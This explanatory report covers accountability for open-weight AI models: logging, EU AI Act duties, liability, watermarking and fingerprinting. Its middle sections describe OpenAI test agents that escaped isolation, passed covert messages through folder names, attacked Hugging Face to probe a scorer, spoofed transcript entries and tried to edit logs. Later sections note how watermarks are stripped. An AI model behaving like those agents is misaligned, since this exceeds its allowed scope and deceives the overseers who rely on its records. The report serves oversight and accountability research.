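# Accountability for Powerful AI Without a Single Operator: Liability, Logging, Bans and Revocation After Release

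## What changes when a model has no single operator?

Accountability for an AI system means that, when the system causes harm, people can find out what it did and who was using it, stop it, and make someone answer for the damage. This is easiest to picture when one company runs the system, which is roughly how OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models work. The company keeps control of the model, and customers send it requests over the internet. It can store those requests, close a customer's account or switch the model off, and anyone with a grievance knows whom to sue. Other developers publish the model itself, as a set of files that anyone may download. Thousands of people and firms can then run copies on machines the developer knows nothing about, and no single party can do everything that a company running its own model can.

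### Weights, operators and intermediaries

The published files hold the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. To run the model, someone loads the weights onto suitable chips, which calculate an output from each input. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do this without the developer's permission.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever its licence says about use. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer this term to "open source" because developers who publish weights often keep back the training data and the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Outsiders can still train it further or merge it with another model, producing a derivative model that may behave quite differently from the original. The developer cannot recall copies once people have them.

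When a model has no single operator, several parties affect what it does. The developer trained the model and decided how to release it. The operator runs a copy, so it can see the inputs and outputs and stop the model. The user gives the instructions. One company or person may fill more than one of these roles. A host is a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers and sells or gives access to it, so the host is the operator and its customers are the users.

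*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes similar distinctions, and calls a company that runs a system and serves it to users a "deployer". It cautions that a deployer could in principle read everything that passes through the system but, out of respect for users' privacy, may choose not to collect or store that data, so there may be no record.

Using a model also depends on intermediaries, which are parties other than the developer and the user. They include hosts, repositories where developers publish weights, cloud firms that rent out servers, and payment companies. The online services on which an AI system acts also receive some information about its use, but only about what it does there. A flight-booking site, for example, receives the booking but not the instructions behind it.

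A model has a single operator when one organisation runs every copy or controls everyone who does. The definition includes control because closed models, whose weights stay private, often reach customers through partners. Microsoft, for example, builds OpenAI's models into its own products, but OpenAI chose Microsoft as a partner and agreed the terms. A developer can't do the same with a stranger who has downloaded the weights.

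### The four tasks of accountability

Suppose an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, breaks into a hospital's network and copies patient records. Holding anyone to account for this involves four tasks:

- Establish what happened: what instructions the agent received, what it did, and in what order.
- Identify who did it. An investigator needs a person or an organisation here, and the name of a model or a network address is only a start.
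- Stop it. This may mean cutting off one user, or every copy if the fault lies in the model.
- Make someone answer for it, by paying compensation, accepting a punishment or changing how they work.

One of these tasks can be done without the others. A host can close an account without learning who was behind it. A court can order a company to pay although nobody has found the attacker. The police may have a full record and a name but still achieve nothing because the culprit lives abroad or has no money. The later sections test each mechanism of accountability (records, identification, liability, revocation and bans) against these four tasks.

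### Four ways to run the same model

How many of the tasks anyone can perform depends a good deal on where the model runs. There are four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Operator | Who can see inputs and outputs | Who holds the user's account details | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, everywhere |
| Open weights run by a commercial host | Host | Host | Host | Host, on its own service only |
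| Self-hosting on rented servers | User | User; the cloud firm does not normally look | Cloud firm | Cloud firm, by ending the rental |
| Self-hosting on owned machines | User | User | Possibly nobody | Nobody without reaching the machine |

One model can move from the top row to all the others in a day, as Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, recently did. When Willison tried it on 23 October 2026 (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), he had to send his requests to Moonshot's own servers because the company had not yet released the weights. It had promised them for 4 November, and it posted them that day on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). For those twelve days, Moonshot could log every request and refuse any customer. Since then, it has been able to do so only for people who still choose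 its service.

A model with no single operator usually still has operators, as the release of the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) lists Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean among the companies that supported K3 on the day its weights came out. These are ordinary businesses with customer accounts and staff who can answer a court order. Each can do for its own customers most of what Moonshot could do for everybody. But a user banned by one host can sign up with another or run the model without a host.

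The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and user bans all require control over access, so nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. Hosts can still choose to apply all three to the copies they run.

When a model is self-hosted, on either rented or owned hardware, the operator and the user are the same party. Renting is quick. Hyperstack, which rents out servers with AI chips, described a run on 28 July, the day after K3's release, in which the model was ready to take requests eleven minutes after the software started. The cloud firm bills the customer but would normally not see what the customer asks the model to do.

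When people run a model on their own machines, even that outside party is missing. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) describes locally hosted models as harder or impossible to monitor. People have legitimate reasons to want this. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. Closed models refused because the material contained real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). This kept sensitive data in-house, and no developer or host could refuse the work. An intruder with the same hardware could also have used the model privately, without a developer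 or host able to refuse.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Holding the weights is of little use without the machines to run them, and Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between a model that is available and one that is accessible. Kimi K3 is an extreme example. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), and Moonshot AI called it the first open model of its size class in the *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Most of the model is divided into 896 "experts", and only 16 of them are used for each small piece of text, which greatly reduces the calculation required. The memory savings are smaller, because any expert may be needed next and all of them have to be within quick reach.

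The files total about 1.56 terabytes. 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) calculates that holding them in memory would take at least 25 Mac minis with the maximum 64 gigabytes each, and that the connections between the machines would be too slow to run the model at a usable speed. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a setup guide for a program that many operators use to serve models, gives a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 data-centre chips (accelerators) or eight comparable ones from AMD, and several machines for real production traffic. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more accelerators. 快刀青衣's *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (2026) estimates that this hardware would cost roughly 17 million yuan, well over two million dollars, and draw nearly 45 kilowatts. This is a commentator's estimate, but the order of magnitude is believable. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters, so it probably needs about the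 same hardware.

K3 is free to download, but most individuals and small firms can't afford to run it on their own hardware. They will use it through Moonshot, a host or a rented server, so a provider will be able to exercise control. 爱范儿 concludes that the release chiefly serves cloud companies, hosts, enterprises and application developers.

Moonshot AI's licence for K3 follows the same commercial logic. It lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds 20 million dollars over twelve months must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Purely internal use is exempt. Moonshot therefore has a contract, or at least a claim to one, with the larger hosts, but it may never learn who runs K3 for their own use.

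The hardware barrier keeps out hobbyists, but not a company, government agency or criminal group with money, and renting lowers the entry price further. People also shrink models so that they need less hardware. The server marketplace Vast.ai, on its page *Kimi K3*, offers versions compressed to one or two bits per weight that fit on a single server, although this kind of compression can make a model less capable.

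Other open-weight models need much less hardware. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, it also published a family of small models trained to imitate R1, some of which could run on an ordinary Mac mini. 爱范儿 points out that most of the people who said they were running R1 at home were running these smaller models. Moonshot did not publish a similar family with K3.

### How far the open models trail

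Who controls downloadable models matters because the best of them, in late 2026, are only a few months behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days by taking each open-weight model's score on a common index, compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026 K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

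The lag on the day of release is a slightly different figure, because the lag keeps growing afterwards. It was 64 days for K3.1 Pro, 95 for K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. There is no obvious trend, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024.

The measured lag also depends on the index used. On another Artificial Analysis index, according to Willison, K3.1 Pro scored 55 when it first appeared on Moonshot's service, above Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and below only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By that measure it had almost no lag. But Raschka notes that the closed laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gap is wider than the public one.

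The gap in hacking ability, which bears most directly on accountability, looks somewhat longer. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The higher figure comes from tests in which models had to attack simulated networks from start to finish. In one, a 32-step intrusion that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. One of the models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused a task, and the testers simply asked again.

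In October, the research group Epoch AI reached a similar estimate using its own cyber index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Because the two estimates use different tests, the difference between them is not evidence that the gap has widened again. Both were published before the weights of K3.1 Pro were released.

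A model six or seven months behind the frontier is still very capable. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 could use security fixes for the Firefox browser to build attacks after the fixes were public but before users had received the update. It did so for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack, and the attacks needed only a single click from the victim.

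AISI treats the gap as preparation time for people who defend computer networks. It is also roughly how long a new level of ability stays with companies that can log its use and ban people who abuse it. If the gap stays at three to seven months, abilities that only those companies can offer in December 2026 will become available for anyone to download between March and July 2027.

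## Who keeps records of what the model did?

A model's operator is in the best position to record what the model does. The operator of an open-weight model may be a hosting service, a hospital, a student or a criminal, and each decides whether to keep an activity log, which is a stored record of the model's inputs, outputs and actions.

### What a log can contain

A chatbot's log can be as short as the user's prompt, the model's answer and the time. An agent's log can also include its tool calls, which are requests to other software to run a command, open a web page or send an email, and the result of each call. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act (their "chain of thought") and save notes for later, and a log can include these too. Account details such as a name, a payment card or a network address are usually in a separate login or billing system, so an investigator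 who has only the log may know exactly what the model did but not who was using it.

The operator already has every input and output on its machines, so it can keep a log without special equipment. Chan and colleagues note that an online service has only its own part of the record. If an agent finds a password on one site, stores it on a second and uses it to log in to a third, each site has a record of one step, which may look ordinary. But the third site has more information than the operator about what happened after the login, so the operator's log can't fully replace the site's.

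Logs can range from occasional samples to a record of every step. More detail helps investigators but costs more and reveals more about users. Chan and colleagues also point out that some harms appear late. Bias in a company's hiring agent, for example, may become clear only after years of decisions, so the logs may have to be kept after the agent is no longer in use.

Storing a log is different from monitoring a model, which means checking its activity in real time and intervening when something looks wrong. Chan and colleagues compare monitoring without logs to a messaging app that deletes abusive messages immediately but doesn't store conversations. When they wrote in 2024, some cloud firms already offered business customers language models with automated checks for abuse and no lasting log. Monitoring catches only what a rule or classifier can recognise at that moment. A log can be used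 to investigate new questions months later, but it prevents nothing if nobody reads it.

### What OpenAI's records revealed

OpenAI had very full logs of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but its monitoring of them was much weaker. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a given flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a secret string that proves success. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they shared Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and began leaving each other messages in its folder names. A flaw in Artifactory also let them reach the internet. They took over a computing environment that a customer of the cloud firm Modal had left open, and used it as a base to break into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging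 Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had received warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call decided to let the run continue. After the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory on 4 July, responders found evidence of an administrator-level takeover. They made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI has since installed monitoring that reads agents' chains of thought. By its own estimate, this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An earlier alert might not have been enough to prevent it, since staff had already let one run continue after an alert.

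The logs were far more useful afterwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where the company gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

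They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agent that started the board had an impossible task, because the flaw in its instructions could not reveal the flag. Such tasks were common. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these 198.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a program, but much of what the agents did next was an attempt to get around one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

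The transcripts also showed how the agents organised themselves. One with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the rest. Agents wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined anyway.

Even this record was incomplete and sometimes wrong. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, because agents had learned to make one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique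 (one command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST"), but they could not rule out better-hidden false entries.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind roughly 5% of the attacking agents, to search and summarise it. These copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the final text. Without a court order, outsiders can see only what an operator agrees to share from its logs.

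### What people outside OpenAI could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack on the company by an autonomous agent system, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had traced the attacker's route through its servers and identified the stolen credentials, but it did not know which model was responsible, or even whether the model was a hosted one with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one.

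Much of the detail came from outside Hugging Face's own servers. On 27 July the company published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company rebuilt about 17,600 actions from logs the agents had left on the hijacked Modal environment. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while it was stopping the intrusion, then matched them against its own. The reconstruction begins on 9 July, two days before any agent ran a command on a Hugging Face server, so records from those servers alone could hardly have reached back that far.

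Hugging Face inferred from this evidence that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. That was a sensible guess, and the agents did take files connected with the test. But Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, and they found that many agents already considered their tasks impossible and were more interested in the scoring.

Identifying the attacker took records from both companies. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about further activity inside its research systems led OpenAI to investigate. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's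 Artifactory server, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI without help.

A third set of evidence was on the open internet. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, describes how outside investigators found chains of shortened web links, each holding a fragment of code and the address of the next link. The investigators decoded more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched its own findings, although it had not known about that list of links, which had been public for over two months.

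### If the attacker had run its own model

If someone had carried out the same attack with an open-weight model on their own machines, Hugging Face would still have its server logs, but the attacker would hold most of the records needed to explain what happened.

| Finding | Where the evidence was | With a self-hosted attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Which servers the agents entered and what they took | Hugging Face's logs | Still available |
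| The sequence of about 17,600 actions | Agents' logs on the hijacked Modal environment | Available only if the attacker leaves similar logs on someone else's machine |
| Scripts passed through shortened links | Public web pages | Probably much less to find |
| Which models took part | OpenAI's records | On the attacker's machines, if anywhere |
| How the agents divided the work | Message board inside OpenAI | On the attacker's machines, if anywhere |
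| Why they attacked | Chains of thought in OpenAI's transcripts | On the attacker's machines, if anywhere |

There would probably be less public evidence, because OpenAI's agents left so much of it while working around limited internet access. According to Swarm traces, their first route to the internet let them fetch pages but not send data, so they built the chains of links to get around this. Someone with an ordinary internet connection wouldn't need those chains. They wouldn't need the Modal environment either, although an attacker might still use a hijacked machine to disguise where the attack came from.

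The loss of the prompts may matter most for deciding who is to blame. OpenAI's records indicate that the agents were originally told to solve test tasks and came up with the idea of attacking Hugging Face themselves. To the victim, this looks much the same as an attack that a person ordered. A self-hosting user could claim that their agent had strayed from its instructions, and that would be hard to disprove without the prompts.

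Investigators also knew where to send their demands. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that by late August, 15 US states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents and Alabama's attorney general had sent a subpoena. Investigators can't send either to someone running a model on a server if they don't know who that person is.

If the police do find the machine, the records on it may be excellent, because many agent programs save their session histories by default. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes a data-theft case that investigators built around recovered local agent logs. But investigators cannot count on attackers being careless enough to leave such logs behind.

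### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) contains the best-known legal duties to keep AI logs. They apply to "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or controlling borders, and systems that serve as safety components in products such as medical devices. In the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work. Chan and colleagues use "deployer" differently.

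Three articles divide up the work:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The record must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and help both provider and deployer monitor the system in use.
- Under Article 19, providers must keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. They must do so for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law sets a different period.
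- Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, again only for logs under their control and for at least six months.

These rules can work for self-hosted models because each party has to keep only the logs under its control. If a firm buys recruitment software built on an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the firm controls the logs and has to keep them. The software company has to build in the logging function but need not keep logs it never receives. The developer of the underlying model is usually neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment system. The duties apply even under an open-source licence, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones.

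The Act originally set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. On that timetable, the six-month rule does not yet bind anyone. Even once it applies, it would do little about an attack like the one on Hugging Face, since hacking is not among the listed uses and a criminal would be unlikely to keep the log for inspectors.

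Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and document relevant information about serious incidents. They must report it without undue delay to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since 2 August 2026, although providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers that publish their models' weights are not exempt from Article 55.

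The Next Web points out that the duties apply only once a company places a model on the market, which leaves a gap even for models whose weights are closed. OpenAI says an unreleased internal research model did most of the work in the July incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was on sale, so one could argue that Article 55 covered its share, but someone would still have to show that the damage was serious enough.

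### How to report an incident you did not see

A developer that has published its model's weights can report only what it learns from other people. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to demonstrate compliance, therefore suggests that developers follow police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It also suggests that they tell users and downstream companies where to send information. A developer that has contracts with large hosts could also require them to pass on serious cases.

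This can work for accidents and for misuse on a host's service, because somebody knows which model was running and may be willing to say so. It fails when the victim does not know which model was used. If an open-weight model had attacked Hugging Face, the company could not have said on 16 July which developer to notify. Official incident reports will therefore tend to undercount self-hosted attacks, and a developer may have few reports only because it hears about few of the incidents.

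Open weights let investigators who know which model was involved run an identical copy and see whether it behaves the same way. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with OpenAI's internal model, because the company had restricted access to it after the incident. However, a rerun is only evidence of what a model tends to do, not of what it did in the incident, and the attacker may have used a derivative model that nobody else has.

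### Logging on the user's own machine

One possible remedy is for the software that runs the model to keep a log that its owner cannot secretly alter. The usual method uses a hash function H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes. For each new entry eₙ, the program calculates a fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ). Changing an old entry would therefore change its fingerprint and every later one.

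The owner could still rewrite the entry and recalculate the whole chain. To guard against this, the program regularly sends its latest fingerprint to an outside party, perhaps every hour. The outside party learns nothing about the log's contents, but if the owner later produces an altered log, its fingerprints will not match the ones the outside party holds.

This helps an organisation that wants others to trust its records. A bank could run an open-weight model privately and later prove to an auditor that it had not edited the log after a complaint. Chan and colleagues suggest creating a further incentive by considering such measures when deciding the legal liability of people who run their own agents.

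But the fingerprints prove only that nobody changed an entry after the program recorded it, not that the entry was true or the log complete. The OpenAI agents that disguised their commands put false information into the transcript as it was recorded, and a chain of fingerprints would have preserved it. The usual protection is to keep the log where the agent cannot reach it, which OpenAI largely did. Some of its agents realised that they could edit the logs inside their own containers but that the real record was elsewhere, and some tried editing them anyway in case it helped.

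Self-hosting makes that separation much harder, because the owner controls the agent, the logging program and the machine. A hostile user can switch the logger off, feed it an invented conversation, or run the weights with a different program that has no logger. The developer can forbid this in the licence but cannot detect a breach. Special chips could in principle sign a statement that a particular logging program is running, and an online service could refuse any agent without that statement. The service would then be responsible for enforcement, and its check would not stop an intruder who bypasses it through a software flaw.

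### The case against logging everything

Chan and colleagues want better visibility into AI agents, but they also describe the dangers of collecting data everywhere. As people hand over more of their affairs to agents, records of what the agents do will also reveal their users' letters, finances and medical questions. Agents are also easier to watch than people because so much of their activity passes through a few companies, and a government could demand access to the data. Chan and colleagues propose collecting more data for riskier activities and limiting who can read it. Statistics would be more widely available than individual records, and named records would be available only for a compelling reason. They cite the US commodities regulator, which collects identifying information on traders whose business exceeds a set threshold.

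The Hugging Face incident also shows the security risk of collecting logs centrally. The agents' records were full of passwords and keys, which is one reason Hugging Face was glad to analyse them in-house. The Swarm traces investigators had to remove credentials and personal information before publishing their data. If every self-hosted model sent its full log to a central store, that store would be an obvious target for thieves. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, nevertheless wants a law requiring companies to publish their agents' traces, including what their engineers asked for. The case for publication is strong when a company's own agents carry out a serious attack, provided that someone removes the secrets first.

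A duty to log all use would not work for everyone with a downloaded model. Lawyers who self-host to protect clients' files would have to keep logs, while criminals would switch the logging off. Nearly everyone would lose privacy, and investigators would still lack records in many of the cases where they wanted them. Logging duties make more sense for identifiable organisations that use AI to make decisions about other people, or that let AI agents handle dangerous equipment, because an inspector can visit them and ask for the log.

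## Can the person who ran the model be found and made to pay?

Someone who uses an AI model to commit fraud is as liable as if they had committed it without one, regardless of who trained the model or whose machine it ran on. The victim can sue for the money, and a criminal court can punish the fraudster and often order repayment.

People can also be liable for carelessness. An AI agent is not a legal person and owns nothing, so a victim has to bring a claim against whoever set it running. That person may escape a claim that requires intent, such as fraud, by saying the agent acted on its own. The victim may still win a negligence claim by showing that the person failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts have had little chance so far to decide how closely people must supervise an agent.

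To get any money, the victim has to find the person who ran the model, prove that person's link to the harm, and collect what the court awards. This is far harder when the person is an anonymous stranger than when a hospital or a bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers. Suing a hospital or a bank over a model is much like suing it over anything else, since it has an address, staff and usually insurance.

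### How a watermark links a text to a model

Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that after an agent causes harm, investigators need to know which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting. Most of the technical research addresses the first question.

One way to link a text to a model is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers do not notice but a program can detect. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software running the model picks the next token, favouring high scores. A common type of watermark works as follows:

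1. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list", which contains a fixed share γ of the vocabulary. To anyone without the key, the list looks random.
2. The software adds a small bonus δ to the score of each green token, so green tokens appear more often than they otherwise would.
3. Someone who has the key can later rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text.

If γ is a quarter, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about six. A text with 90 would be more than six standard deviations above that, which almost never happens by chance.

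This suits a company that runs its own model. With an open-weight model, a program on the user's machine adds the bonus, and the user can turn that step off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

### Building the watermark into the weights

A developer can instead alter the weights before release, so that the model is more likely to produce green tokens whatever software runs it. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) does this in the model's last layer, a matrix U that turns the internal state h into token scores, Uh. It adds another matrix, ΔW, to U, so the scores become Uh + ΔWh, and the extra term replaces the bonus.

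ΔW is the product of three matrices. The first places internal states with similar meanings close together, the second uses that position to select one of a fixed set of green lists, and the third raises the scores of the tokens on that list. Because passages with similar meanings tend to get the same list, some of the pattern remains when somebody rewords the text.

To test a text of T tokens, the developer compares how probable each token is under the marked model and under the original, and averages the logarithm of the ratio:

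LLR = (1/T) × Σ log [ p_marked(token) / p_original(token) ]

A high score suggests that the marked model wrote the text. The developer has to keep the original last layer secret, because anyone who had it could recover ΔW by subtracting it from the published layer. A developer therefore can't use this method on a model whose original weights are public, and police would need the developer's help to test a text. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that the score is not a formal statistical test. The score's usual value on unmarked text depends on where the text came from, so an expert witness could not quote one error rate for every case.

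### What happens when people change the model

Many people compress open-weight models, train them further (fine-tuning) or merge them by combining their weights. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face alone. Most of these people have no interest in the watermark, but their changes can still damage it.

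Scharff and colleagues mostly tested watermarks that a model learns by imitation. The developer trains the model to copy the outputs of a version whose software adds the green-list bonus. Bakshi and colleagues tested one of these alongside their own watermark. GaussMark, another rival to their watermark, adds random noise to some of the model's weights. The table gives the share of marked texts that each test still detected after a change, with the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake.

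| Change | Watermark | Texts still detected | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression to 4 or 8 bits per weight | OpenStamp | About 100% | Bakshi and colleagues |
| Rewording of the text by a language model | OpenStamp | 91% on one model, 79% on another | Bakshi and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | OpenStamp | 100% of news passages, 70% of answers to instructions | Bakshi and colleagues |
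| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Learned by imitation | 95% of news passages, 9% of answers to instructions | Bakshi and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on one subject, such as maths or German | Learned by imitation | 15–25% in that subject, 28–40% elsewhere | Scharff and colleagues |
| Equal merge with an unmarked model | GaussMark | 34% | Scharff and colleagues |

Before these changes, the tests detected about 98% of texts carrying the watermark in the fifth row and 89% of those carrying GaussMark. Earlier tests in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) also found compression harmless, but found that existing watermarks did not last well under other changes.

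The models and training data differ between rows, so the table is not a ranking. But in both sets of fine-tuning tests, the watermark weakened most in the kind of text the model was fine-tuned on. This is a problem for investigators, because someone who fine-tunes a model on scam emails presumably plans to use it to write them.

Scharff and colleagues offer a partial remedy for the way merging weakens watermarks. At each training step, they blend the marked model with the unmarked original in varying proportions and train the blend to show the watermark. This raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points with one common merging method. The technique helps preserve the watermark when ordinary users merge models for other reasons, but someone who wants to remove it can still keep fine-tuning the model or have an unmarked model rewrite the text.

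These tests used models with up to about 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to a model like Kimi K3, which is hundreds of times larger. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, an investigator who checked one innocent person's essay against 200 marked models would expect about two false matches. Bengio and colleagues add that people can forge watermarks as well as remove them, so a match could also come from someone trying to blame another person's model.

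Few developers seem to use techniques for tracing their models. Casper and colleagues looked at the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025 and for several image and video generators. None of the reports mentioned such a technique, although some developers may have used one without saying so.

### Fingerprinting a model

Unlike the watermarks described above, which identify a model's text, a fingerprint identifies the model itself. Fingerprinting works best when investigators have the weights, for example from a seized computer. The method in *SELF* (2025) calculates a fingerprint from the singular values and eigenvalues of a model's weight matrices. These numbers describe how a matrix stretches its inputs. On a benchmark of 65 models, the method recognised 97.9% of related pairs with 1% false positives. It mainly failed on a model that contained only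 a small proportion of another model's weights.

Identifying a model is harder for investigators who can only send it questions. With many fingerprints, the developer trains the model to give a strange reply to a strange question, keeps both secret, and later puts the question to a suspect service. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning, compression or even a different set of standing instructions often stops this from working. A dishonest host can also filter out strange questions and replies.

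Their alternative is to train the model to watermark only what it writes on one topic or in one language, such as French. The developer sends the suspect service about 1,000 ordinary questions in French, joins the answers and counts the green tokens. Each answer looks normal, and the signal gets stronger as the text gets longer. Gloaguen and colleagues detected the fingerprint every time across 25 common changes to the model or its settings and five deliberate attempts to defeat it.

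A developer has to implant that fingerprint before release. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, instead use habits that a model already has. They take four coding questions, make four misspelt versions of each, and collect ten answers to every version from both the suspect model and its possible parent. A separate program turns the answers into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and they measure how each misspelling shifts the average answer. A derivative model should react to a given misspelling in much the same way as its parent. With K = 16 misspelt questions, the similarity score is

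τ = (1/K) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · (sᵢ − s̄)

where rᵢ and sᵢ are the two models' shifts for misspelling i, scaled to the same length, and r̄ and s̄ are their averages. Subtracting the averages removes reactions that a model has to any misspelling at all. At 1% false positives, this identified 40% of derivative models, the best result among methods that need only the answers and no training. An older method with access to the weights identified 63% on the same benchmark.

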